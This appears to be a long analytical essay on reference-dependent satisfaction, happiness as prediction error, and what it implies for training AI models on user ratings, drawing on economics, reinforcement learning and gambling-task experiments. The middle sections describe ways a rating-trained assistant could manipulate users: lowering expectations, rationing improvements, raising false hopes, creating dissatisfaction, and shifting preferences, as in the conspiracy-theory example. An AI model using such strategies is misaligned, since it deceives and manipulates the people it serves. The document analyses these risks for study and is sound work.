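The adaptation-level formula from Frederick and Loewenstein involves no forecast. Satisfaction u is the current level X minus the reference point AL, and each day the reference point closes a fraction a of the gap between them. (Temporal-difference learning turns into this formula if γ is zero and the learner treats every situation as the same.) Adding up satisfaction now gives a much worse result, also worked out here. The daily change in the reference point is a·u_t, so u_t is that change divided by a, and the sum over any period is

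u₀ + u₁ + … + u_(T−1) = (AL_T − AL₀) / a

In Frederick and Loewenstein's example week, the reference point began at 3 and would be 5.125 by the following Monday. The seven daily feelings add up to 4.25, which equals the change of 2.125 divided by 0.5.

The sum depends only on where the reference point starts and ends. If a benefit comes and goes and the reference point returns to its starting value, the sum is zero however long the benefit lasted. Suppose an assistant's quality rises from 3 to 5 and later falls back to 3, with a = 0.5.

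| Improvement lasts | Satisfaction while it lasts | Satisfaction afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 days | +3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 years | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| For ever | +4 | none | +4 |

When satisfaction is summed, three years of better answers count for no more than one day of them, and even a permanent improvement counts for only as much as two days of the initial pleasure. Three years of back pain would likewise add up to zero if the pain eventually stopped, because the relief afterwards would cancel it.

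Discounting rescues part of this. If later satisfaction counts for less, the bad feelings after a loss no longer fully cancel the good ones before it. The discounted sum of satisfaction works out as

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γa)

times the discounted sum of the levels, measured from the starting reference point. If people adapted to everything at the same speed, this would rank policies correctly, although the signal would be faint. With γ at 0.99 and a at 0.5, the factor is about 2%, and ordinary noise in the ratings could easily swamp it.

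People don't adapt to everything at the same speed, though. For a benefit to which they adapt slowly, with a at 0.01, the factor is about 50%. A developer who trained on discounted satisfaction would therefore value that benefit about 25 times as highly as an equally large one to which people adapt quickly. If users got used to accurate answers within days but took months to get used to a charming manner, the training would strongly favour charm. (Whether they do is an empirical question, and these speeds are made up.)

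The two sums differ so much because the person registers a coming loss or gain differently in each case. With fixed forecasts, her satisfaction when a benefit ends depends on what she expected all along, and she never gets used to the benefit. With a reference point that follows the past, she does get used to it, and is less satisfied when it ends as a result. Real people presumably do some of both.

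### Why a mind might work this way

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, argued that a feeling that fades when nothing has changed could be a good design if happiness is a tool for choosing between options. In their model, a hunter-gatherer decides how to look for fruit, and natural selection favours whatever link between harvest and happiness leads to the largest harvests. The model assumes that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, since a brain is finite, and that the forager can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

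Because the range of happiness is limited, it makes sense to use it to distinguish the outcomes that matter to the decision, just as a voltmeter gives a more precise reading on the right setting. Rayo and Becker find that as the forager's errors of perception become very small, the best arrangement is a single step in happiness. She is as happy as possible if the harvest is at least what the best available choice would yield on average, and as unhappy as possible if it is less. If extreme feelings are a burden on the body, the step softens into an S-shaped curve, much like the one in prospect theory.

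The step has to move as conditions change. If the effect of a good season tends to carry over entirely into the next, the last harvest is the best guide to what is now possible, so it becomes the reference point. If the effect wears off or depends on several seasons, the reference point is a weighted combination of past harvests. The neighbours had the same weather, so their harvests are informative too, and the forager has a reason to compare herself with them. In all these cases her expected happiness is the same in every period, however much fruit she has been collecting.

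If human satisfaction works like this, it is good for comparing options available at the same time but very poor for measuring how a life is going over the years. Like prospect theory, this supports using side-by-side choices rather than average ratings. But the model shows only that such a mind would be efficient under certain assumptions, not that people have one. Selection in the model also favours the harvest rather than anyone's welfare, and the harvest stands for things like food and mating that helped people's ancestors reproduce.

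Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested a related idea by simulation. Their agents moved around a grid looking for a square with food, which was worth 1 point per step, while avoiding poison and traps. The researchers scored the agents on the points they collected but let them learn from a different, "subjective" reward, made up of three parts:

- the points themselves, r
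- r minus what the agent had come to expect from that action
- r minus a fixed aspiration level, which the researchers chose

The expectation part resembles the temporal-difference error but leaves out new information about the future. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, and compared the best agent of each type over 100 grids. The table shows their average points.

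| | Points only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts elsewhere after each find | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

An aspiration level helps because every empty square the agent has visited becomes disappointing, which pushes the agent towards squares it has not tried. Getting used to the food helps when the food moves. In a simplified version with four squares, an agent that learned from points alone came to value the food square at up to 100 and stayed there long after the food had gone. An agent with both expectations and aspirations valued it at about 1 and soon left. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, some agents with aspirations alone began to avoid the food because finding it sent them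 back to a starting square they had come to dislike. Adding expectations prevented this and raised the average from 103 points to 130.

Dubey and colleagues then supposed that an agent's happiness was its subjective reward. On that assumption, the most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be pleased with every empty square and would most likely never find the food. In a simpler task with ten options whose payoffs kept drifting, the best agent raised its aspirations at every step and collected 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for an agent that learned from points alone. But the best agent's subjective reward kept falling, so anyone judging it by its satisfaction would have thought it was doing worse and worse.

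When the ten options were almost equally good, however, agents with aspirations did no better than agents without them and were less satisfied throughout. Dubey and colleagues warn that their happiness measure is very simple and doesn't clearly separate liking something from wanting it. They also gave the agents their aspiration levels, whereas people have to acquire theirs. The simulations are good evidence that a relative signal can help a learner, but much weaker evidence about why people have one.

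Gershman suggests that such a signal could also be used to choose goals. An agent that maximised reward might solve a maze and then retrace the same route for ever. An agent that sought positive prediction errors would move on to something it couldn't yet do once it knew the way, because its expected error in the maze would have fallen to zero. Gershman points to evidence that people often prefer a rising series of payments even when it adds up to less. He also argues that such an agent would find it hard to fool itself. If it decided that everything was rewarding, it would soon expect this, and the errors would vanish. This argument doesn't cover cases where somebody else manages the agent's expectations. Gershman presents the proposal as a framework that still has to be developed into a practical algorithm.

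### Predictable pleasures

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised a problem for the idea that satisfaction is a prediction error in *Unpredictable Reward, Predictable Happiness*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his example, you learn on 1 January that you have won a billion dollars. The money arrives on 1 February, and on 1 March you buy a Ferrari and go out for an expensive dinner. Alexander guesses that 1 January would be the best of these days and that the arrival of the money would be something of an anticlimax, because you knew it was coming. But you would presumably enjoy the Ferrari and the dinner even though you knew about them too. People who have cake on every birthday still like the cake. He concludes that there may be two kinds of happiness, only one of which is cancelled by predictability.

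Daswani and Leike's distinction between pleasure, which is the reward r, and happiness, which is the prediction error, gives one answer. On 1 January there is no reward yet, but expectations jump, so the error is large. On 1 February there is still no reward and little news, so the error is close to zero. On 1 March the dinner brings a real reward. The error is again close to zero because the dinner was planned, but the pleasure of eating it is r, which expectation does not reduce. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) makes a similar distinction. It treats joy and distress as temporal-difference errors but counts sensations such as sweetness and pain as part of the reward, with a fixed meaning, so a predictable cake still tastes sweet even though it brings no joy in this sense.

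This answer preserves the model by narrowing its claim. If ordinary happiness includes enjoying the cake, the temporal-difference error is only one component of happiness, which is roughly what Alexander said.

In a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander collected other replies. One commenter, Grognoscente, argued that the brain produces pleasure and surprise separately, so people still enjoy what they expected but care less about the enjoyment, because surprise makes it memorable and motivating. Another, Excavationist, pointed out that a brain can't calculate a prediction error without also storing the prediction, so the estimate of value must exist somewhere and could be what a long and happy marriage feels like. A third suggested that money is special because it is already a kind of prediction about future pleasures, so expecting to have it is very like having it, whereas expecting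 to eat cake is nothing like eating it.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes distinguished what people consciously predict from what they expect at a gut level. A person who has read that cocaine feels wonderful may completely believe it and still not crave cocaine as an addict does. If only gut-level expectations cancel happiness, a planned dinner can still be a pleasant surprise at the gut level. This could also explain why a widow keeps missing her husband in the mornings, long after she has consciously accepted his death. It explains the birthday cake less well, because thirty birthdays should be enough to train gut-level expectations. Alexander had already noted a difficulty for the related idea that some predictions never fully adjust. The monkeys' neurons stopped responding to the juice altogether, though the monkeys presumably still liked it.

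The neuroscience is less settled than the monkey experiments suggest. Another commenter cited work by Kutlu and colleagues, who found that dopamine in part of the brain's reward system tracks how noticeable an event is, whether good or bad. They found that it matches a reward prediction error only in some situations. If they are right, the dopamine findings give less support to the idea that satisfaction is a prediction error. The algebra of the sums would not change, because it depends only on what satisfaction is, not on which chemical carries it.

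Gershman's paper contains a formula that could accommodate both of Alexander's kinds of happiness. It gives a weight w to the value itself and the rest to the expected prediction error:

w·V + (1 − w)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − w)V̂

V is the true value of a situation and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. As the estimate becomes accurate, satisfaction fades towards w·V, a fraction of the true value, rather than towards zero. With w at 0.3, an assistant worth twice as much as another would still give twice the satisfaction to users who were completely used to it, though the difference in satisfaction would be only 30% of the difference in value.

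Whether w is zero or merely small matters a great deal to a developer. If w is zero, experienced users' ratings carry no information about how good the product is. If it is small but positive and roughly the same for everything, their ratings are a better guide than newcomers', as with the absolute term in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. A user who taps the thumbs up for a correct tax answer in her fourth month might be reporting a small pleasure that lasts or a small surprise that day, or she might just be tapping out of habit.

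## What an AI gains by changing a person's expectations

An assistant can make a user more satisfied by giving her better answers or by changing what she compares them with. If developers train it on satisfaction alone, both count as success. Whether changing the comparison increases the assistant's reward depends on which ratings developers collect and how they combine them. The adaptation-level formula is simple enough that we can work this out for particular strategies.

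### When the AI can change what a person wants

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, and a fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed reward function with a whole family of them. In their dynamic-reward version, the person is always in some cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a can change both the outside situation s and θ:

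T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to s′ and θ′

R_θ(s, a, s′) = how a person in state θ scores that step

A person may score the same step quite differently depending on their state, so the designer has to decide which state's score to use.

In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some or do nothing. He scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing them once turns him into a believer, who scores seeing more at 100. Over two steps, his scores total 0 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories both times and 20 if it leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores will make him a conspiracy theorist.

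Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but will be glad of it once she is moving. Many people would find this influence acceptable, or at least much less objectionable than what happened to Bob, so one can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate.

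The paper compares eight objectives that an AI could pursue, and its table applies each of them to Bob and two other people. One is Derek, adapted from Parfit, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if the AI pushed him into it. The other is a reader who enjoys clickbait at first, then becomes disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek? | Serves clickbait? |
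|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at that step | Yes | No | At the last step |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial | The person as she was at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been by then without the AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | As in real-time, but the AI must leave her natural development unchanged | No | No | No |
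| Myopic | The person as she is now, ignoring all later steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | No | No | No |

None of the eight objectives is satisfactory. Most reward some influence that people would object to, and the cautious ones often permit only inaction. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time reward objective. They compare standard RLHF to the final reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

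An AI that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait, and YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon also gives the AI time to influence people slowly and benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if influence permanently raises the average score the AI can achieve, that influence becomes optimal under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough.

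### Making the reference point the changeable part

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes reference-dependent models among the formal accounts of how preferences change, since new expectations change what counts as a gain. Carroll and colleagues are more hesitant. They think being satiated or learning something new generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but they point out that current methods for learning rewards from people don't separate these effects from preferences.

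The adaptation-level formula fits into the framework if θ is the reference point and the score is quality minus θ. Any fixed reference point subtracts the same amount from every step, so every fixed reference point gives the same ranking of policies, by total quality. Users with high and low standards therefore agree that higher-quality answers are better. This makes the case easier than Bob's, because his earlier and later selves disagree about conspiracy theories.

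The initial objective and ParetoUD would therefore both favour the assistant that provides the most quality. The real-time objective might not, because the reference point changes between the scores it adds up. Carroll and colleagues show more generally that this objective can reject a policy that every version of the person prefers. Unfortunately, users' ratings supply the real-time score.

### Lowering expectations beforehand

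Suppose an assistant warns a user that it may well get her question wrong, and this lowers her reference point from 7 to 5. She now experiences an answer of quality 6 as a gain instead of a loss, although the answer hasn't changed.

Under the adaptation-level formula, the effect also lasts beyond the first period. With an adaptation rate of 0.2, lowering the reference point by 1 raises satisfaction by 1 at first, by 0.8 in the next period and so on, for a total of 5. If the rater judges every step by her final standard, the AI gains even more from lowering it, because all the earlier steps look better too.

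This assumes that the user doesn't mind the warning. If bad news itself lowers her satisfaction, as it does when satisfaction is a temporal-difference error, the warning lowers it by as much as the pleasant surprise later raises it, and the total is unchanged. But a thumbs up given after the answer doesn't include how she felt about the warning. It also doesn't distinguish an accurate warning, which is useful to her, from an excessively gloomy one.

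Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious, hypothetical case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat better, and she ends up content with the diet she had wanted to change. An AI that learns to lower people's standards to improve its ratings seems so far to exist only in models and thought experiments.

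### Releasing improvements in steps

Now suppose a developer could raise an assistant's quality from 0 to 10 today, or add one point each period for ten periods. The user's reference point starts at 0, and she adapts at a rate of 0.2. Her satisfaction under the two plans is:

| Period | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Sum of all ten | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points at once | 10.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 44.6 | 100 |
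| 1 more point each period | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 32.1 | 55 |

The immediate release produces more total satisfaction, but the slow release gets higher ratings from the sixth period on, and by the tenth it scores 4.5 against 1.3. A company that judged by its latest ratings would therefore prefer the slow release, even though that release had given users little more than half as much quality.

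Adding up the ratings ranks the two plans correctly but understates the difference between them. Under the slow release, total quality is 45% lower, but total satisfaction is only 28% lower. If quality then stays at 10 under both plans and the developer keeps adding ratings, both satisfaction totals approach the same value, 50, because the total depends only on where the reference point starts and ends.

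If quality keeps rising by one point per period, satisfaction settles at 5, which is the rate of improvement divided by the adaptation rate. This level doesn't depend on how good the assistant already is. An assistant that had to keep its ratings above some minimum would therefore have a reason to save improvements for later.

These figures assume that satisfaction rises in a straight line with quality. In the 1980s the economist Richard Thaler concluded from the curve in prospect theory that people feel better if gains come separately and losses come together. If the reference point catches up completely between steps, the 1992 formula gives a total value of 10 for ten gains of 1 and 7.6 for a single gain of 10. Ten losses of 1 total −22.5, while a single loss of 10 comes to −17.1. Duraj and He (2019) show in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* that, in that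 case, equal steps are the best way to get from a low level to a high one.

Thaler's rule has a weaker effect when adaptation is slower. With the 1992 curve, the immediate release in the example above is still ahead after ten periods, by 36.6 to 27.7. The slow release overtakes it, by 44.9 to 42.5, only if the developer keeps adding up ratings long afterwards. The rule may also fail for small amounts of time, where people seem to prefer gains together and losses apart. This matters because much of what an assistant does is save people a little time.

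People like payments that rise over time, so users might not object to improvements that arrive slowly. But the case for an AI rationing those improvements still rests on modeling.

### Raising hopes that later drop

A well-meaning adviser can be tempted to give false hope. In Duraj and He's model, a person feels each change in her expectations, but doubling a change less than doubles the feeling. She learns the truth at the end. The adviser knows it from the start and wants to maximize the sum of her feelings.

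Suppose a job applicant thinks she has a 50% chance of getting the job, but her adviser knows the company will reject her. An encouraging hint would raise her estimate to 60%. With the 1992 exponent and no loss aversion, the hint is worth +0.13 to her and adds only 0.09 to her eventual disappointment. The adviser does better by lying, even when the disappointment is counted in full. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the extra disappointment grows to 0.21 and lying no longer benefits the adviser.

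An applicant who understood the adviser's motives would ignore the hint. Duraj and He prove that if people have little or no loss aversion, this distrust makes all communication useless, so they learn nothing until the end. With enough loss aversion, the adviser has less reason to lie and good news becomes believable again. Distrust gives chatbot users only limited protection, since most of them probably don't work out what the chatbot's training rewarded.

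Even an adviser who could commit to an honest policy might let a person's hopes rise before disappointing her. In one of Duraj and He's examples, the person starts out thinking a good outcome is 50% likely and receives news over five periods. As long as no bad news comes, her estimate rises to about 56%, 63%, 72% and 83%, and finally to 100%. If the outcome is bad, the adviser tells her so in a randomly chosen period, and until then her estimate rises in the same way. Her estimates are correct on average, because she knows that silence is only weak evidence of success.

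An AI has a much stronger incentive to raise hopes if it is rated before the outcome is known. The rating then reflects the applicant's hope but not her later disappointment, so loss aversion doesn't restrain the AI. Clickbait works similarly, since the reader clicks before finding out that the article is poor. Raising hopes is the strategy with the most empirical evidence. Carroll and colleagues point to documented clickbait in recommender systems, and experiments that trained language models on immediate approval have produced inflated expectations.

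### Creating a lack in order to relieve it

Suppose a user is completely used to an assistant of quality 10. Its quality drops to 0 for one period, then returns to 10. Her satisfaction is −10, followed by +2, +1.6, +1.28 and so on. The positive values add up to 10, which cancels the −10, so the AI gains nothing.

The prospect theory curve flattens, so one large loss counts for less than a long series of small gains, but it also gives losses more weight than gains. Without that extra weight, known as loss aversion, the drop would count for 7.6 and the relief for 10.3, so the assistant would gain by creating the lack. Loss aversion raises the drop to 17.1, which outweighs the relief. However, if the assistant was unavailable during the bad period and nobody could rate it, the developer would record only the relief.

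In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the AI changes someone's behaviour by making him dissatisfied. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can persuade him to aim for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he now worries and feels that he is failing, and his score for each step drops from −1 to −5. The initial objective favours doing this because the original Charlie wanted to drink two units, while the real-time objective favours leaving him alone. Judging by the original reference point worked well for the quality of answers, but it can go badly wrong when the AI can use dissatisfaction to get results.

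Withholding something can also be harmless. In the model from *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), a listener's enjoyment of a song falls as it repeats and recovers while she hears other music. A recommender that accounts for this will stop playing the song for a while, and most listeners would approve.

Researchers have studied this strategy in people, but they have studied an AI's use of it only in models. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2008 study by Nelson and Meyvis of how interruptions disrupt adaptation to pleasant experiences. In that study, people's happiness with a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. The researchers controlled the experience, so the study doesn't show that an AI would discover the strategy on its own.

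### Recommenders that move their users

Curmei and colleagues built a simulated recommender whose users change in response to what they see. A list of numbers π represents the user's tastes, another list v represents each item, and her rating is higher the better the two match. They modelled adaptation as a steady drift back to a baseline:

π_(t+1) − π_t = γ(π_baseline − π_t)

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation. Here adaptation changes the user's tastes, whereas in the adaptation-level formula it changes the standard by which she judges. The recommender also can't affect the baseline. If adaptation were the only effect, her tastes would return to the baseline whatever the recommender did, and trying to influence them would bring no lasting gain.

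Another part of the model is closer to reference dependence. The user compares each rating with a weighted average of her earlier ones, and her tastes shift towards items that are better than usual and away from those that are worse. When the recommender always chose the item with the highest predicted score, the simulated users went through cycles. A user became more and more enthusiastic about an item until her expectations caught up. A small disappointment then started a decline, and the recommender kept choosing the item until she had lost interest completely. Once her expectations had sunk low enough, another item could pleasantly surprise her, and the cycle began again.

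The recommender was only choosing the best-scoring item at each step, not creating boredom in order to relieve it. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest that they may reflect a weakness in the model.

Curmei and colleagues' clearest example of a recommender gaining by influencing its users relies on mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. In a simulation, they programmed a recommender to offer only items in the direction the user's tastes were already moving. It did worse than a standard recommender for users with fixed tastes, but for users whose tastes moved towards whatever they saw, it achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption by shifting what they liked. Both results are common signs of a good recommender. This simulation left out adaptation, which limited how far tastes moved in their other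 runs. They did not test any of the models on a deployed system, and they say such testing is needed before anyone uses the models in one.

Later researchers have mostly used the work for its psychological models. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites it as an example of taking models of users from psychology instead of learning them from data, and *Ex2Vec* (2023) draws on its account of how mere exposure can create feedback loops. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the same three effects to choose when to show people ads. In its model, the value of each ad is a benefit that depends on how many ads came before it, minus a penalty for annoyance from recent ads, which fades with time. The best schedule spaces the ads almost evenly if the annoyance fades quickly, but puts more of them at the very beginning and the very end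 if it fades slowly.

In this model, adaptation affects how many ads to show but not when to show them, because it depends only on the number of ads and never wears off during a break. Darmasubramanian and colleagues give 0.98 as a real-world value for the fraction of annoyance that persists from one unit of time to the next, and credit it to Curmei and colleagues, whose study contained only simulations. Darmasubramanian and colleagues also used their own model to compare their schedule with simpler ones, so its advantage over even spacing depends on viewers behaving as the model assumes.

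## Laboratory studies of momentary happiness

The simulations above use assumed rules for how people's feelings respond to what they get. Psychologists have tried to measure such rules by letting people win and lose small sums of money and asking them every few rounds how happy they are. These experiments give good evidence that people's happiness depends on more than how much they have won. The evidence that it follows prediction errors specifically is weaker than it appears in the original study, and almost none of it concerns adaptation.

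### The gambling task

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave 26 people £20 each and put them in a brain scanner. Over 150 rounds, each person chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some gambles could only win money, some could only lose it, and some could do either. Anyone who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three rounds, they moved a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy" to show how they felt at that moment.

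No prize was larger than £3, yet successive happiness ratings typically differed by 17 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the average participant had £28.51, but average happiness had fallen from 60 to 54, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Rutledge and colleagues explained the ratings with this equation, in which each sum runs over all the rounds so far:

Happiness_t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

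CR is the sure amount, if the person took it in round j. If she gambled instead, EV is the gamble's expected value, meaning the average of its two outcomes, and RPE is the reward prediction error, here just the amount she received minus EV. The baseline is w₀, and the other weights set how strongly each kind of event affects her. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less. (In temporal-difference learning, γ discounted the future. Here it discounts the past.)

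The fitted γ averaged 0.61, so a pound won five rounds ago had only about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. The equation explained an average of 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. Daswani and Leike give the weights as 0.52 for sure amounts, 0.35 for expected values and 0.80 for prediction errors, on standardised ratings. The immediate effect of a few outcomes is then:

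| Choice | Result | Expected value | Prediction error | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure £1 | £1 | – | – | +0.52 |
| Gamble on £2 or nothing | £2 | +1 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Gamble on £2 or nothing | £0 | +1 | −1 | −0.45 |
| Gamble on losing £2 or nothing | £0 | −1 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Gamble on losing £2 or nothing | −£2 | −1 | −1 | −1.15 |

Getting nothing is a disappointment in one gamble and a relief in the other. This is reference dependence in about its plainest form.

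The weights also imply that an assistant can increase satisfaction by lowering expectations. Warning someone to expect £1 less lowers her satisfaction by 0.35 at first but raises it by 0.80 when the result arrives, so there is a net gain even if the developer counts her reaction to the warning. If satisfaction were an exact temporal-difference error, the two effects would cancel out. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could make an hour's delay feel like good news by first announcing a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, though they expect this might have other bad consequences for the airline.

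Two further experiments tested the equation. In one, the screen always displayed the participants' current earnings, and the weights were much the same. In the other, the 21 participants never saw the results of about half their gambles. They were still happier after choosing a gamble with good prospects, even if they never learned the result.

In a smartphone version, 18,420 unpaid players made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. Rutledge and colleagues divided them into 92 groups. All three weights were positive in every group, and the prediction-error weight exceeded the expected-value weight in all but one. The basic pattern is therefore not the result of chance in a small sample, or of people trying to please an experimenter in the room.

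In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives a lot of dopamine, rose and fell with the same quantities as happiness did. But a statistical test did not show that wins and losses affected the happiness ratings through this activity.

### How much expectations add

For someone who gambles, the two terms in the equation combine:

0.35·EV + 0.80·(reward − EV) = 0.80·reward − 0.45·EV

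If the two weights were equal, EV would cancel out and happiness would depend only on recent rewards, much as the monkey's two surprises always added up to the juice. So a person who felt every change in her prospects equally strongly would give the same ratings after each result as a person who had no expectations. The evidence that expectations affect happiness therefore comes from the difference between the two weights, and we need to know how much of the variation in happiness that difference explains.

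It explains rather little in the smartphone data. Daswani and Leike reanalysed the ratings of 17,658 players, leaving out those whose ratings never changed, and fitted a separate forgetting factor to each player.

| Model of happiness | Mean correlation with ratings | Median variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rutledge and colleagues' equation | 0.60 | 47% |
| Recent rewards only | 0.59 | 46% |
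| Temporal-difference error | 0.56 | 41% |
| Temporal-difference error with loss aversion | 0.60 | 48% |

The game was a poor test of whether expectations matter. An average round was worth 5.5 points, while a single result could be as large as 220, so subtracting what people expected changed the numbers very little. The experiment with hidden results was a better test because it separated the effect of expectations when people made a choice from their effect when people saw the result. There, the model with prediction errors explained a median of 43% of the variation, against 39% for a model with rewards alone. Happiness also fell as a gamble's expected value rose, controlling for the reward. I take this as evidence that expectations matter, but the effect is modest.

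People's happiness could have stayed flat as they got richer without any adaptation. A sum of recent winnings stays flat if people keep winning at the same rate, because old wins drop out as new ones come in. The forgetting factor doesn't measure adaptation either, since it describes how quickly people get over an event, and nothing in the game lasted long enough for them to get used to it.

If happiness reflects only recent rewards, each pound raises a few ratings and then has no further effect, so a developer who adds up the ratings counts every pound about equally. Under Rutledge and colleagues' equation, a pound that a gambler fully expected adds less than half as much to the sum as one she didn't expect. The sum is still of some use under either model, whereas the adaptation-level formula made it worthless.

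### Winning and the size of the prize

In the gambling task, a big surprise always meant a big change in money. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the two. Its 75 participants bet on one of two cars in a series of races. In one set of 80 races, the better car won 80% of the time throughout. In the other set, the better car changed every 20 races. The points available for each car appeared on screen and varied at random, so participants had to learn only which car was likely to win.

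This gives two possible errors. The probability prediction error is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the person's estimated chance of winning. A win that she thought 80% likely gives an error of 0.2, whether it pays 5 points or 50. The reward prediction error also takes the points into account. In the stable races, the probability error explained 50% of the variation in happiness and the reward error explained 38%. When the better car kept changing, the figures were 44% and 39%. Participants cared about the points when choosing, and often bet on the less likely car if it paid enough, but the size of the prize had little to do with how happy they were afterwards.

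Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness follows whatever is useful for learning, and they would expect it to follow prize size in a game where people had to learn prize sizes instead of the chance of winning. Their own comparisons leave room for the simpler explanation that people mostly like winning. Adding the estimated chance of winning to the model raised the variation explained to 58% in the stable races and 62% in the changing ones, while a model that counted only wins and losses, with no expectations, reached 57% and 63%. A more careful comparison favoured the model with expectations in the stable races and neither model in the changing ones.

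The learning account faces another difficulty. When the better car kept changing, participants updated their estimates about three times as fast, as they should have, but the effect of the past on their moods did not fade any faster.

Either explanation poses a problem for training on approval. If users respond to answers as these people responded to races, a thumbs up shows that the answer worked but barely reflects how much depended on it. Training on such ratings would do little to make an assistant more careful with a mortgage question than with a crossword clue.

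### Other people's winnings

The reference point can also include what somebody else gets. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), 47 people played some rounds in which they and a partner faced the same gamble but had separate draws. A computer model actually made the partner's choices. Participants were less happy when they got either less or more than the partner. Adding terms for these two kinds of inequality raised the explained variation in happiness from 39% to 44%.

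If a partner's outcome sets the reference point, people should be less happy when they fall behind their partner and happier when they get ahead. In fact, they were less happy in both cases. Rutledge and colleagues interpret the reaction to getting ahead as guilt, and people whose guilt was stronger than their envy at falling behind gave away more money in a separate game. Guilt and envy were unrelated across individuals, so correcting a happiness rating for social comparison would require knowing how strongly the person who gave it feels each one.

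Momentary happiness depends more on one's own winnings than on a partner's. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants' own rewards in the current round accounted for 16% and 20% of the variation in happiness, and their partners' rewards for 5% and 6%.

### Replications and rival models

In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the gambling task with 50 people, half the stakes and a preregistered analysis plan. They again found three positive weights, with a larger weight on prediction errors than on expected values. The equation explained 54% of the variation. Past rounds affected happiness for longer than in the original study, with a forgetting factor of 0.81, perhaps because people could see their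 total earnings for most of the game.

The original study also found that its equation beat several alternatives, but this result did not replicate. When Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared nine models person by person, the original equation fitted best for 26% of people, and a model with only rewards fitted best for 20%. For most people, the best-fitting model included prediction errors, but there may be no single equation that describes everyone.

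Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the role of expectations. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports a larger weight on prediction errors than on expected values in all four of its gambling datasets, one of them clinical. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, found no role for expectations. Their 163 volunteers played a version of the gambling task, answered quiz questions or solved puzzles in which every answer was defensible, so the researchers could fix the sequence of "right" and "wrong" in advance. In all three tasks, the best model used only the feedback people received.

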